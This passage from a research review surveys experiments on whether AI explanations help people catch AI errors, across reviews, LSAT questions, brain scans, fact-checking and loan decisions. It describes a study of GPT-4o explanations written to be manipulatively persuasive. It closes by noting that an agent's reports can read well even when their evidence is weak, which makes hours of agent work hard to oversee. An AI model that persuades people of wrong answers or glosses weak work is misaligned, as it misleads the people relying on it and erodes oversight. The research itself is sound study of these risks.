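Bansal and colleagues designed their experiment around this problem by choosing AI systems about as accurate as the participants, who therefore had little to gain from deferring to the AI more often. The participants judged whether beer reviews and book reviews were positive, or answered multiple-choice logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. The explanations were highlights of influential words for the reviews and written arguments for the LSAT questions.

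People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence made better decisions than either people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not increase this advantage. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

Because of this result, researchers testing an explanation now have to compare people who see a recommendation with the explanation to people who see the same recommendation without it. They also have to analyze the results for right and wrong advice separately. They can learn little about the explanation by comparing people who have an explained recommendation with people who have no AI.

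### The average over 106 experiments

The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues shows that it is unusual for a team to beat both of its members. They screened 5,126 papers and found 74 that measured the accuracy of people, the AI and the team on the same task. These papers describe 106 experiments, many of which tested several conditions, so the analysis contains 370 effect sizes, each comparing one team with one baseline.

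The researchers expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Teams did worse than the better of the human and the AI, with an average g of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the team would be about 2 points below its better member. Teams did better than people working alone, with an average g of +0.64, but this figure may be too high because the researchers found signs that journals favoured studies in which the AI improved on unaided people.

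Team performance depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was more accurate alone. When people were more accurate, teams outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone, by an average effect size of 0.46. When the AI was more accurate, as in 249 of the 370 effect sizes, teams did worse than the AI alone, by an average of 0.54. The AI is also more accurate in the bank example, where the loan officer gets 75 of 100 decisions right and the model gets 80.

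Explanations made no detectable difference to team performance. Teams fell short of their better member by 0.25 on average with explanations and by 0.21 without them. Showing the AI's confidence had no significant effect either. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should give both topics less attention and study how to divide the work between people and AI.

That advice goes further than the result supports. The analysis mostly compares different experiments, and researchers may have added explanations more often when the tasks were harder. It also averages over heatmaps, highlighted words and written arguments, so a benefit from one kind of explanation could cancel harm from another. About 98% of the variation in the results reflects real differences between experiments rather than sampling error. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of explanations depends on factors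 such as the type of AI, but they had too few experiments to test this.

The AI systems in the analysis are also old by now, since the papers appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Deep neural networks account for 198 of the effect sizes, simpler machine-learning models for 107, and simulated systems whose answers the researchers wrote themselves for 65. People chose between options or estimated a number in 336 cases, and created something, such as a text, in only 34. The average shortfall was 0.59 with the simpler models and close to zero with deep networks. It also shrank from 0.56 in papers from 2020 to about zero in those from 2022 and 2023. The tasks may have changed over the same period, so this trend does not prove that better AI makes better teams. Still, the overall average is a poor forecast for teams that use current language models.

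### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested explanations from newer models on two kinds of reasoning. The participants were university science and engineering students who earned money for each correct answer.

In the first experiment, 27 students worked on visual puzzles, choosing the missing panel in a grid of figures from eight options. Each student first answered a puzzle alone, could change the answer after seeing the AI's choice, and could change it again after seeing an explanation. Half of the session used written explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, and the other half used heatmaps for DCNet, a neural network trained on such puzzles.

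| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After an explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Students became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. On puzzles where a student had at first disagreed with the AI and the AI was wrong, accuracy was 33.7% both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, accuracy fell slightly, from 64.8% to 62.0%. So unlike in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, explanations did not make people follow the AI more often.

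One reason may be that the students had already committed to an answer twice before they saw an explanation. The study also had no group that looked at the puzzle a third time without an explanation, so part of the rise in confidence may have come from the extra time.

The second experiment avoided this by giving each student only one kind of support. It had five groups of 20, and each student solved ten puzzles. For the four groups with an AI, the researchers chose puzzles so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. Students without AI were right 24.6% of the time. The groups with AI were right between 53.5% and 60.5% of the time, so the best group about matched the AI's own 60%. Students who also saw a written explanation, a heatmap or the AI's probability for each option did not do significantly better or worse than those who saw only its answer.

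The groups differed more in error recovery, the share of the AI's wrong answers that students replaced with the right one. Error recovery was 16.2% with written explanations (13 of 80 decisions) and 37.5% with probabilities (30 of 80). The difference across the four groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.055), but with only 20 people per group, the experiment was too small to establish or rule out such a difference.

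The third experiment used LSAT questions and ChatGPT-5, again with 20 students per group and an AI that was right on six out of ten questions. The expert explanations came from the study by Bansal and colleagues.

| What students saw | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and language-model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
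| Answer and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Language-model explanations did what explanations are supposed to do: they helped students accept more of the AI's right answers and correct more of its wrong ones. Bansal and colleagues had found no benefit from explanations on this type of question. Students who saw the explanations scored 72.5%, well above the AI's 60%. This does not establish complementary performance, because no group answered the questions without AI. But students who saw only the AI's answer scored 48.5%, so unaided students probably would not have reached 72.5%.

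The figure for corrected errors is based on only four questions, the ones ChatGPT-5 got wrong. Obvious flaws in its explanations for two of them could account for much of the result. The paper also reports the same test statistic for accuracy and for error recovery, so one of the two may be a misprint. Even with the most helpful explanations, students left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

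Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal questions, while people have to translate them back into shapes to use them on visual puzzles. This is plausible, but the experiments also differed in the AI model, the quality of the explanations and the usefulness of the probabilities. ChatGPT-5 often assigned a very high probability to a wrong LSAT answer, so its probabilities did little to warn students that an answer was wrong. The probabilities were more spread out on the puzzles.

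### Explanations written to persuade

A language model can argue well for a wrong answer, so a more persuasive explanation may do more damage. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* with 320 people recruited online. Half predicted from census data whether a person earned more than a certain amount, and half predicted whether a pupil would pass a class. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, gave a prediction for each case and was right about 70% of the time.

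A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. The explanations appeared word by word to discourage skimming. The extremely persuasive ones contained exaggerated and manipulative language.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups, although the researchers had expected it to fall as explanations became more persuasive. Explanations increased how often people followed the AI, and neutral ones had the clearest effect. The effect of somewhat persuasive explanations was close to statistically significant. The increase was smaller with extremely persuasive explanations, perhaps because participants found them unconvincing, and participants took much longer to decide after reading them.

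In an unplanned analysis, much of the extra reliance came from cases where the AI was wrong. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling right advice from wrong. About 30% of them were more accurate than the AI, as were 31% of those given neutral explanations, compared with 23% and 24% in the two persuasive groups. These shares did not differ significantly.

The formula for the loan officer's accuracy helps explain why people can rely on an AI more without becoming more accurate. If the AI is right 70% of the time and people accept 5 percentage points more of both its right and its wrong advice, their accuracy increases by only 2 points. An experiment of this size could easily miss such a small gain. If their acceptance of wrong advice rises a little more than twice as much as their acceptance of right advice, the gain disappears.

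Participants learned after every decision whether they had been right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) analyzed earlier experiments and found that explanations were associated with better team results when people had such feedback. In this study, however, combining explanations with feedback did not improve accuracy.

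### Doctors reading brain scans

Crowd workers and students have little experience with the tasks in these experiments. Doctors might use an explanation better, because they can compare it with what they know. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues tested this with 35 Canadian neurosurgeons, 21 of them still in training, in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*. Each neurosurgeon read up to 25 brain scans and decided whether the tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade of glioma, or a lower-grade tumour.

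The doctors judged each scan alone, again after seeing the AI's prediction, and a third time after seeing a heatmap of the regions that had influenced the prediction. The researchers had chosen SmoothGrad from 16 explanation methods because its heatmaps were the most faithful to this model. The doctors' average accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the heatmap as well. The increase from adding the heatmap was not significant (p = 0.35). The AI alone was right on 88.0% of the scans, and the doctors were not significantly more accurate than that with or without the heatmap.

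The individual decisions show what happened. The table counts all 759 decisions at each stage.

| | Doctor alone | After the AI's prediction | After the heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor and AI both right | 576 | 612 | 616 |
| Only the doctor right | 50 | 42 | 43 |
| Only the AI right | 94 | 58 | 54 |
| Both wrong | 39 | 47 | 46 |

After seeing the prediction, the doctors changed 44 decisions, always to agree with the AI. Of these changes, 36 corrected a mistake and 8 replaced a correct decision with a wrong one. After seeing the heatmap, they changed only 13 decisions, 9 for the better and 4 for the worse. The doctors did not correct most of the 94 mistakes that the AI could have helped them fix, and the heatmaps led them to fix very few.

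Before showing each heatmap, the researchers asked the doctor whether they wanted to see it, and 23 of the 35 doctors said yes for fewer than 30% of scans. Doctors were more likely to want a heatmap when they disagreed with the AI. Jin and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps failed because they gave no reasons for the predictions and described no clinical features that could help a doctor recognize a wrong one. For example, a heatmap can mark the tumour correctly without showing why the model classified it as aggressive.

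Participants in this experiment also saw the explanation last, after making two judgements, which may have reduced its effect. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a review of 51 studies with clinicians, describes a deployment in a working emergency department that did not have this problem, though it gave physicians the AI's predictions and heatmaps together. The 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses, even though the model was highly accurate.

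Overall, the review counts 34 studies that directly measured an effect on clinical decisions: 23 positive, 6 mixed, 4 with no effect and 1 negative. But the positive group includes the neurosurgeon study, where almost all of the increase from 82.5% to 88.5% came from the AI's prediction. Any study that compares doctors alone with doctors who have both a prediction and an explanation can make the explanation seem more helpful than it was.

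Of the 51 studies, 33 had ten clinicians or fewer, and Ud Din and colleagues rate only eight as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer cases with increasingly detailed explanations. More detail made the explanations harder to understand and the diagnoses less accurate, while trust stayed the same.

Only six studies directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from the AI's errors. Two found that they do, and both used explanations designed for that purpose. In another study, researchers deliberately made the AI give wrong answers in some cases, and clinicians went along with it in 86% of them. By contrast, 24 of 33 studies found that explanations increased trust.

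### Cheap checks and signs of competence

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. On their account, explanations often fail because most describe how the AI reached its answer, and a person can fully understand that process without knowing whether the answer is right. They also argue that an explanation's faithfulness is largely irrelevant to whether it helps someone make a decision.

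The main example is a maze, similar to those in an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues. The AI states whether there is a way through, and its explanation highlights a path. A person can follow the highlighted path in seconds, whereas finding one can take a long search. If the path runs into a wall, the person knows that the explanation is wrong and can search for a way through. This works even if the AI is less accurate than the person, because the person has to solve only the mazes for which the AI's path fails. It works less well when the AI says there is no way through, because a person cannot confirm that by looking at one path.

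The time it takes to check a recommendation matters because people have other things to do. Suppose a wrong decision is as bad for the loan officer as losing 50 minutes of work, and the model is wrong 20% of the time. A check that always catches the error saves an average of 0.20 × 50 = 10 minutes. If checking takes 15 minutes, the officer does better to accept the recommendation unchecked. An explanation that shortens the check to 5 minutes makes it worthwhile. If the model were wrong only 2% of the time, the check would have to take less than a minute.

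Fok and Weld support their account with 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer, and all five teams outperformed both the human alone and the AI alone. The tasks in these five included mazes, trivia questions and questions that people could check against a Wikipedia passage. In the other 24, the explanation did not allow verification, and only three teams outperformed both the human and the AI. Two of those three results came from Bansal and colleagues, whose participants did as well when they saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence.

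The other main account is that people treat an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, so they accept more of its answers without examining the reasons it gives. Fok and Weld cite evidence that explanations can increase trust regardless of their quality. Under this account, explanations should lead people to accept more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong. If explanations instead make answers easier to check, people should accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

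| Result | Cheaper checking | Sign of competence |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words in reviews: people accepted more right and more wrong advice | Explains why accuracy did not improve, but not the extra acceptance | Fits |
| Written explanations of income and exam predictions: reliance rose, much of it on wrong advice | Explains why accuracy did not improve, but not the extra reliance | Fits, except that the most persuasive texts did not have the largest effect |
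| Heatmaps on brain scans: 13 of 759 decisions changed | Fits | Does not fit |
| Language-model explanations of LSAT questions: people corrected more errors | Fits | Does not fit |
| Highlighted paths in mazes: the team beat both members | Fits | Does not fit |

Both accounts could be right if people check an answer when that is easy and rely on appearances when it is not. The neurosurgeons could not verify a tumour grade from a heatmap, but they had enough expertise to form their own opinion and little reason to be impressed by the heatmap. Crowd workers who predict a stranger's income cannot check the answer and have little relevant experience, so a fluent written explanation may sway them more.

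Fok and Weld decided which explanations allow verification after the results were known, which weakens the checking account because some cases are borderline. For example, they classify the written arguments for LSAT questions in the study by Bansal and colleagues as unverifiable, yet the language-model explanations that Cohen and colleagues used for LSAT questions helped students find errors. Both results fit the account if the language model's arguments were easier to check than the experts'. Students rated the language model's arguments as clearer, at 4.40 against 3.70 out of 5, but clearer arguments are not necessarily easier to check. A stronger test would measure how long people need to verify an answer with and without each explanation, and use those times to predict which explanations will help.

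A loan officer cannot verify today whether an applicant will repay over the next five years, even with a SHAP chart. But the officer can verify smaller claims. If the explanation attributes a low estimated chance of repayment to a debt of £15,000, the officer can check whether the applicant has already paid it off. An explanation that points to the document behind each important figure might therefore help more than one that gives each figure's exact influence.

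### When a team can beat both of its members

Experiments can show how often teams succeed, but the conditions for success follow from counting. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, classify each case by whether the person's own judgement, the AI's advice and the final decision are right. Cases in which the AI and the final decision are both right, or both wrong, count equally for the team and for the AI. The team therefore beats the AI only if

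(cases where the AI is wrong and the final decision is right) > (cases where the AI is right and the final decision is wrong)

The same condition, with the person's own judgement in place of the AI's advice, determines whether the team outperforms the person working alone. Complementary performance requires both conditions.

The neurosurgeons met only the second. After seeing the heatmap, they were right in 43 cases where the AI was wrong, but wrong in 54 cases where the AI was right, so the team made 11 more errors than the AI would have made alone. The team could have done much better, because either the doctor's first judgement or the AI's prediction was right in 720 of the 759 cases. Someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 95% of the time.

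Knowing how accurate each member is overall does not help with this choice. An officer who knows only that the model is right more often does best to follow it every time, and the team is then exactly as accurate as the model. Campagner and colleagues cite Peng and colleagues, who showed that a rule based only on the two members' overall accuracy generally cannot produce complementary performance. Donahue and colleagues identified further cases in which rules that give each member a fixed weight cannot produce it.

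The officer therefore needs information that helps tell which disagreements the model is right about. This could come from an explanation, the model's confidence in the case, or something the officer knows about the applicant. If the officer is never right when the model is wrong, an explanation can help only by leading the officer to an answer that neither had at first. This may have happened when the LSAT students read a flawed argument and worked out the correct answer.

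A more accurate AI makes the conditions harder to meet. Suppose the officer judges 400 applications and gets 75% of them right, with errors independent of the model's. The table shows the results if the officer correctly overrules the model whenever only the officer is right.

| | Model right 80% of the time | Model right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Only the officer is right | 60 cases | 15 cases |
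| Only the model is right | 80 cases | 95 cases |
| Wrong overrulings the team can afford and still beat the model | 59 of 80 | 14 of 95 |

With the weaker model, the officer can reject the model's answer in almost three quarters of the cases where only the model is right, and the team still does better than the model. For the team to do better than the stronger model, the officer has to accept the model's answer in at least 81 of the 95 cases where only the model is right, and reject it in all 15 cases where only the officer is right. This helps explain why teams in the meta-analysis fell short mainly when the AI was more accurate than the person. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest another reason, that people who are better at a task may also be better at judging when to trust the AI.

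People may also stop trying to correct the AI. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found that when the AI had a strong advantage, doctors could become less likely to correct it, and the team lost the benefit of a second opinion. They call this a dominance trap. Teams could still outperform either the doctors or the AI alone, even when doctors sometimes followed wrong advice, as long as the doctors and the AI tended to make different mistakes.

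Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a human-AI team may be worth using even if it makes more mistakes overall than the AI alone. In radiology or bail decisions, a few rare errors can do far more harm than all the others, so it may be worth keeping a person who prevents them. A bank could apply the same reasoning to its largest loans. It would then need to know whether an explanation helps loan officers catch the errors that would lose the most money, and an experiment that reports only average accuracy does not measure that.

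## Helping people use explanations to catch AI errors

A loan officer can have a faithful explanation and still not use it to catch the model's mistakes. Researchers have tried to change this by varying things such as when the officer sees the explanation, how much of the model's reasoning it includes, and whether the officer later learns the correct answer.

### Telling people whether they were right

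An officer who gets outcome feedback learns the correct answer after each decision. Over time, the officer might notice that the model is often wrong about self-employed applicants when its explanation emphasizes time in the job. Without feedback, the officer could read hundreds of explanations and never find out which ones accompanied wrong predictions.

Berger and colleagues looked for signs of this effect in the 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had collected. The typical study had one session, with no practice or feedback, and the median number of decisions was 30. Only ten studies gave feedback in any condition. The table compares teams with whichever did better alone, the human or the AI, so a positive effect means the team did better than both.

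| Conditions | Effect sizes | Average effect (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Human-AI teams with explanations but no feedback clearly did worse than their better member alone. Teams with both explanations and feedback tended to do better than either member alone, but the interval for this difference includes zero. When people had no explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is.

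None of the 74 studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so this link is only a correlation. The studies with feedback may have used easier tasks or more useful explanations. When Berger and colleagues accounted for other study features, such as task type, the effect kept the same direction, but 24 effect sizes are too few to rule out such differences. Marusich and colleagues gave all their participants feedback, and explanations still did not make them more accurate.

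Three of the studies published data on individual decisions. In these, people learned to follow an AI that outperformed them if they had informative signals to learn from. Following a better AI raises accuracy, but it is a different skill from spotting the AI's mistakes.

A bank would find it hard to provide this kind of feedback. Learning is harder when feedback is late or unreliable, and a borrower can take years to default. Officers could instead practise on old applications with known outcomes, which would require only training time. But the bank knows the outcomes only for people it lent to, so the practice would teach officers little about applicants whom the model wrongly refuses.

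### Deciding before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can accept an answer. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions with an AI adviser. In the first, people decided on their own and could change their answer after seeing the advice. In the second, they had to wait 30 seconds for the advice, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

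The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient to replace 75% of the time. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognized and described how well each of four substitutes would work. When the AI was wrong, it had overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, so a careful person could notice that this ingredient was missing from the list.

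The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. The ordinary designs showed the advice and the explanation immediately.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient across all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled error recovery, but people with no AI still did much better on the same questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The AI was right on three quarters of the questions, and the averages imply that people answered about 72% of those correctly with the ordinary designs and 67% with forcing. Buçinca and colleagues did not test this difference. If it is real, forcing caused enough underreliance to cancel most of its benefit.

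The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so there is no evidence that the 30-second wait worked better than the button, which takes much less time. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5), but not as more difficult. People who trusted the AI more, or liked the system more, tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A bank that chose the design its officers liked best could therefore pick one that helps them catch fewer errors.

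Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others on the full task, which included finding the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, these people's success rate rose from 2% to 11%, while everyone else's went from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change. But both groups became much better at picking the ingredient to remove, improving from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26% respectively, so forcing helped both notice the error.

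Committing to an answer first can also make people less willing to give it up. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied this in a trivia tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. Each team agreed on an answer, saw two AI teammates' answers with their confidence and reasons, and then gave a final answer. Teams did better than the people or the AI alone, but they missed a correct AI suggestion more often (3.9%) than they abandoned a correct answer for a wrong suggestion (1.7%).

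Underreliance rose to 64.5% when one of the AI teammates agreed with the team's wrong answer. Strong teams were especially prone to this. The AI's stated confidence did not help, because it was barely better than chance at showing who was right when people and AI disagreed. Teams gave up wrong answers 12% more often when the AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question. With practice, their error rate fell from 28% to 18% over the tournament. Every team had to answer first, so the tournament cannot show whether answering first helped or hurt them.

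### Evidence instead of a verdict

An AI can also show only the evidence and leave the conclusion to the person. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with people who checked the accuracy of sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model. Their AI fact-checker splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. It does this 50 times, takes the most common verdict as its answer, and uses the share of valid runs that reached this verdict as its confidence.

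On 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of several raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using the raters' vote for those 280 sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest was 89.3% accurate, better than either alone.

The researchers then tested which parts of the AI's output would help raters with the difficult sentences. They split the raters into ten groups of about 72 people. The table compares seven of the conditions with unaided raters.

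| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% (significantly better) | 64.0% (no significant change) |
| Verdict | Significantly better | No significant change |
| Verdict and confidence | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
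| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% (significantly better) | Significantly worse |
| Two full arguments for opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

Search results with quotations were the only assistance that significantly improved accuracy on the difficult sentences as a whole, to 73.3%. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, but not when it was wrong. The result fits Fok and Weld's account, because a quotation makes a claim quicker to check. Jain and colleagues add that the quotations may have been accurate and useful even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them.

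In a later round, the researchers collected more ratings per sentence from people who saw the quotations. These raters' majority vote was right on 84.5% of the difficult sentences, which raised the combined system's accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. Some of this gain may have come from practice, because the researchers compared these raters with unaided raters from the first round.

By the final round, practice had raised unaided raters' accuracy from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences, and quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult ones. Showing the AI's verdict and confidence along with its reasoning now made raters less accurate overall. A bank could therefore find that assistance that helps new officers no longer helps them a year later.

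Reading the quotations probably also takes time. In the first round, raters working alone completed about 25 ratings an hour, while those with quotations later completed about 15. But the sentences rated with quotations were also harder, which may account for much of the difference.

Miller goes further in separating evidence from conclusions. According to Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, he argues that an explanation works better as evidence for a person to weigh than as support for a conclusion the system has already reached. For example, a loan officer might suggest that an applicant will repay, and the system would list the evidence in the file for and against this. If the officer then considered whether the applicant would default, the system would do the same for that possibility.

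The two opposing arguments in the fact-checking study are only a rough test of this proposal, because the AI chose both positions and argued for a verdict each time. Showing both arguments prevented overreliance, but raters did no better than without help. Letting people choose the hypotheses might keep them more involved, but it would also limit the system to possibilities they think of, so an officer who never considers fraud would not see the evidence for it.

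### Signals of where the AI is weak

If officers knew which kinds of cases the model tends to get wrong, they could focus on those. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested a signal of where the AI is likely to err with 272 people, who used census data to judge whether a person earned more than $80,000. The AI, a standard machine-learning model, was right 80% of the time.

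To produce the signal, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict when the AI would be right. The tree sorted people into groups, and some participants saw how often the AI had been right about others in the same group. For example, they might see an accuracy of 82.5% for similar individuals next to the overall accuracy of 80%. Other participants saw a plain confidence score or less information.

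| What people saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence score | 82.5% |
| Prediction and the AI's record on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than a separately recruited group without AI. The record on similar people was no better than the confidence score, which most models can provide without a second model.

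Whether each signal helped or harmed people depended on whether it was right. The researchers chose cases so that the signal was low for half of the AI's errors and misleadingly high for the other half. Compared with showing only the prediction, showing a low confidence score reduced the odds of following wrong advice by about 40%, and showing a low record reduced them by about 45%. A high confidence score nearly tripled those odds, and a high record nearly doubled them. The differences between the two signals were not significant. A bank would therefore need to know how often its signal is low when the model is wrong. The decision tree in this study was only 66% accurate at predicting whether the AI was right.

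*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) describes the same experiment for an audience of doctors and calls the record on similar cases especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. The original results do not support this, because in those cases the record made people more likely to follow the wrong advice than the prediction alone did. Participants also made better decisions without reporting a better understanding of the AI, and the paper suggests from this that people learn how far to rely on an AI through exposure rather than explanation. The experiment could not test this, since everyone had the same amount of practice and received feedback after every decision.

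Showing how different parts of an AI system judged a case might also reveal the system's weak points. Mishra and colleagues had 240 people decide whether used cars were overpriced. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, assessed each car three times, once from the photographs, once from the technical details, and once from both together. All participants saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the two separate ones. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the separate verdicts agreed.

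| | Combined verdict only | Separate verdicts also shown |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts agreed: people accepted right advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Verdicts agreed: people rejected wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Verdicts disagreed: people accepted right advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Verdicts disagreed: people rejected wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

People treated agreement as confirmation, although it was no indication of whether the advice was right. When they saw the separate verdicts, their accuracy on these cars was about 66% instead of 62.5%, because they followed the AI more often and it was mostly correct. But they caught a third fewer of its errors. Seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions.

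Written explanations similarly increased accuracy by making people accept more of the right advice, but they had no significant effect on how often people rejected wrong advice. Even with both additions, people were right only 66.9% of the time, less than the AI's 75%.

This experiment may underestimate the value of showing disagreement. In a real system, disagreement may well predict errors, and people might learn to use it if they got feedback, which these participants did not get. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict and telling people what the conflict means for the advice's reliability, but they have not yet tested this.

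### Fitting the explanation to the reader

A warning about the AI does not correct a reader's own mistake. Suppose an officer believes that ten years in the same job outweighs almost any debt. A contrastive explanation could compare the refusal with the approval the officer expects, and show that the debt matters more for this applicant than the ten years in the job. Jain and colleagues cite studies in which contrastive explanations reduced overreliance but increased underreliance. To address a specific misconception, the system also has to infer what the person believes, and a wrong inference could waste the person's time or confuse them.

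People can also misread an explanation by assuming it answers a question it does not address. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing explanations so that each corrects the likely misreading of the other. In its example, a feature attribution shows that cholesterol contributes most to a patient's predicted risk of a heart attack, and the patient may conclude that lowering cholesterol is enough. A counterfactual shows that the prediction would change with lower blood pressure and more exercise, but on its own it might suggest that these are the main causes of the high risk.

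A good pair should overlap enough for people to connect the two explanations, but not so much that the second adds nothing. Xuan and colleagues write the new information in a second explanation Y, for someone who already has X, as

information gain = H(Y) − I(X; Y)

where H(Y) is the amount of understandable information in Y and I(X; Y) is the amount that X and Y share. Decision rules and counterfactuals overlap too much, because both describe which values lead to which result. A counterfactual for one patient and a ranking of features for all patients have too little in common. The formula looks more exact than it is, because the framework has no single way to measure understandable information and suggests substitutes such as the number of features. Xuan and colleagues have not tested the pairs on people, and a second explanation also takes more time to read.

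Another approach is to rewrite one explanation for different readers. In *Who Are You Explaining To?*, Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns the same SHAP scores into separate texts for patients, doctors and data scientists. One language model plans the text, a second writes it and a third checks it against the scores. In one case, the third rejected a patient's text because it listed high blood pressure and gender as reasons for a predicted stroke, although both had lowered the predicted risk.

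AI judges usually recognized which reader each text was for. They preferred the system's texts for patients and doctors to those of simpler systems, but not its texts for data scientists. The patient texts are still fairly difficult, at the level of the last year of American high school by a standard readability formula.

Musicco and colleagues also asked 15 people, five from each group, to rate the texts on clarity, usefulness, effort, and whether the explanation had increased their trust in the AI. However, the diabetes model behind some of the texts was right only 68% of the time. A text that increases trust in a wrong prediction does harm, but it would count as a success under these ratings. Neither the AI judges nor the survey tested whether readers could tell when the model was wrong.

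Even a well-adapted explanation has no effect if nobody reads it. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (Beretta and Rinzivillo, 2026) applies Sharot and Sunstein's theory that people seek information when they expect it to help them act, feel better or understand more. People often misjudge all three. Someone who considers the AI reliable may see no use in checking it, and someone planning their finances may skip a list of risks because it is unpleasant to read.

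The paper is a theoretical argument without data of its own, but it fits the behaviour of the neurosurgeons who rarely asked to see heatmaps. They asked more often when they disagreed with the AI, which is when an explanation might have affected their decision. This suggests offering explanations when people disagree with the AI instead of in every case. The risk is that people would not look for an explanation when they and the AI have made the same mistake.

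### Reviewing hours of agent work

All the experiments described so far involve short decisions about a meal, a sentence, a trivia question or a car, but an AI agent may work for hours before a person sees the result. In a bank, an agent might collect an applicant's records, calculate their cash flow and write a credit report, which an officer then has to approve.

*Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, a research agenda by Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), describes three reasons why an AI agent's work is hard to oversee. The agent chooses and revises its steps as it goes, so nobody knows in advance what it will do. Its reports can read well even when the evidence behind them is weak. The agent itself can also change between tasks, for example through an update or what it has stored in memory.

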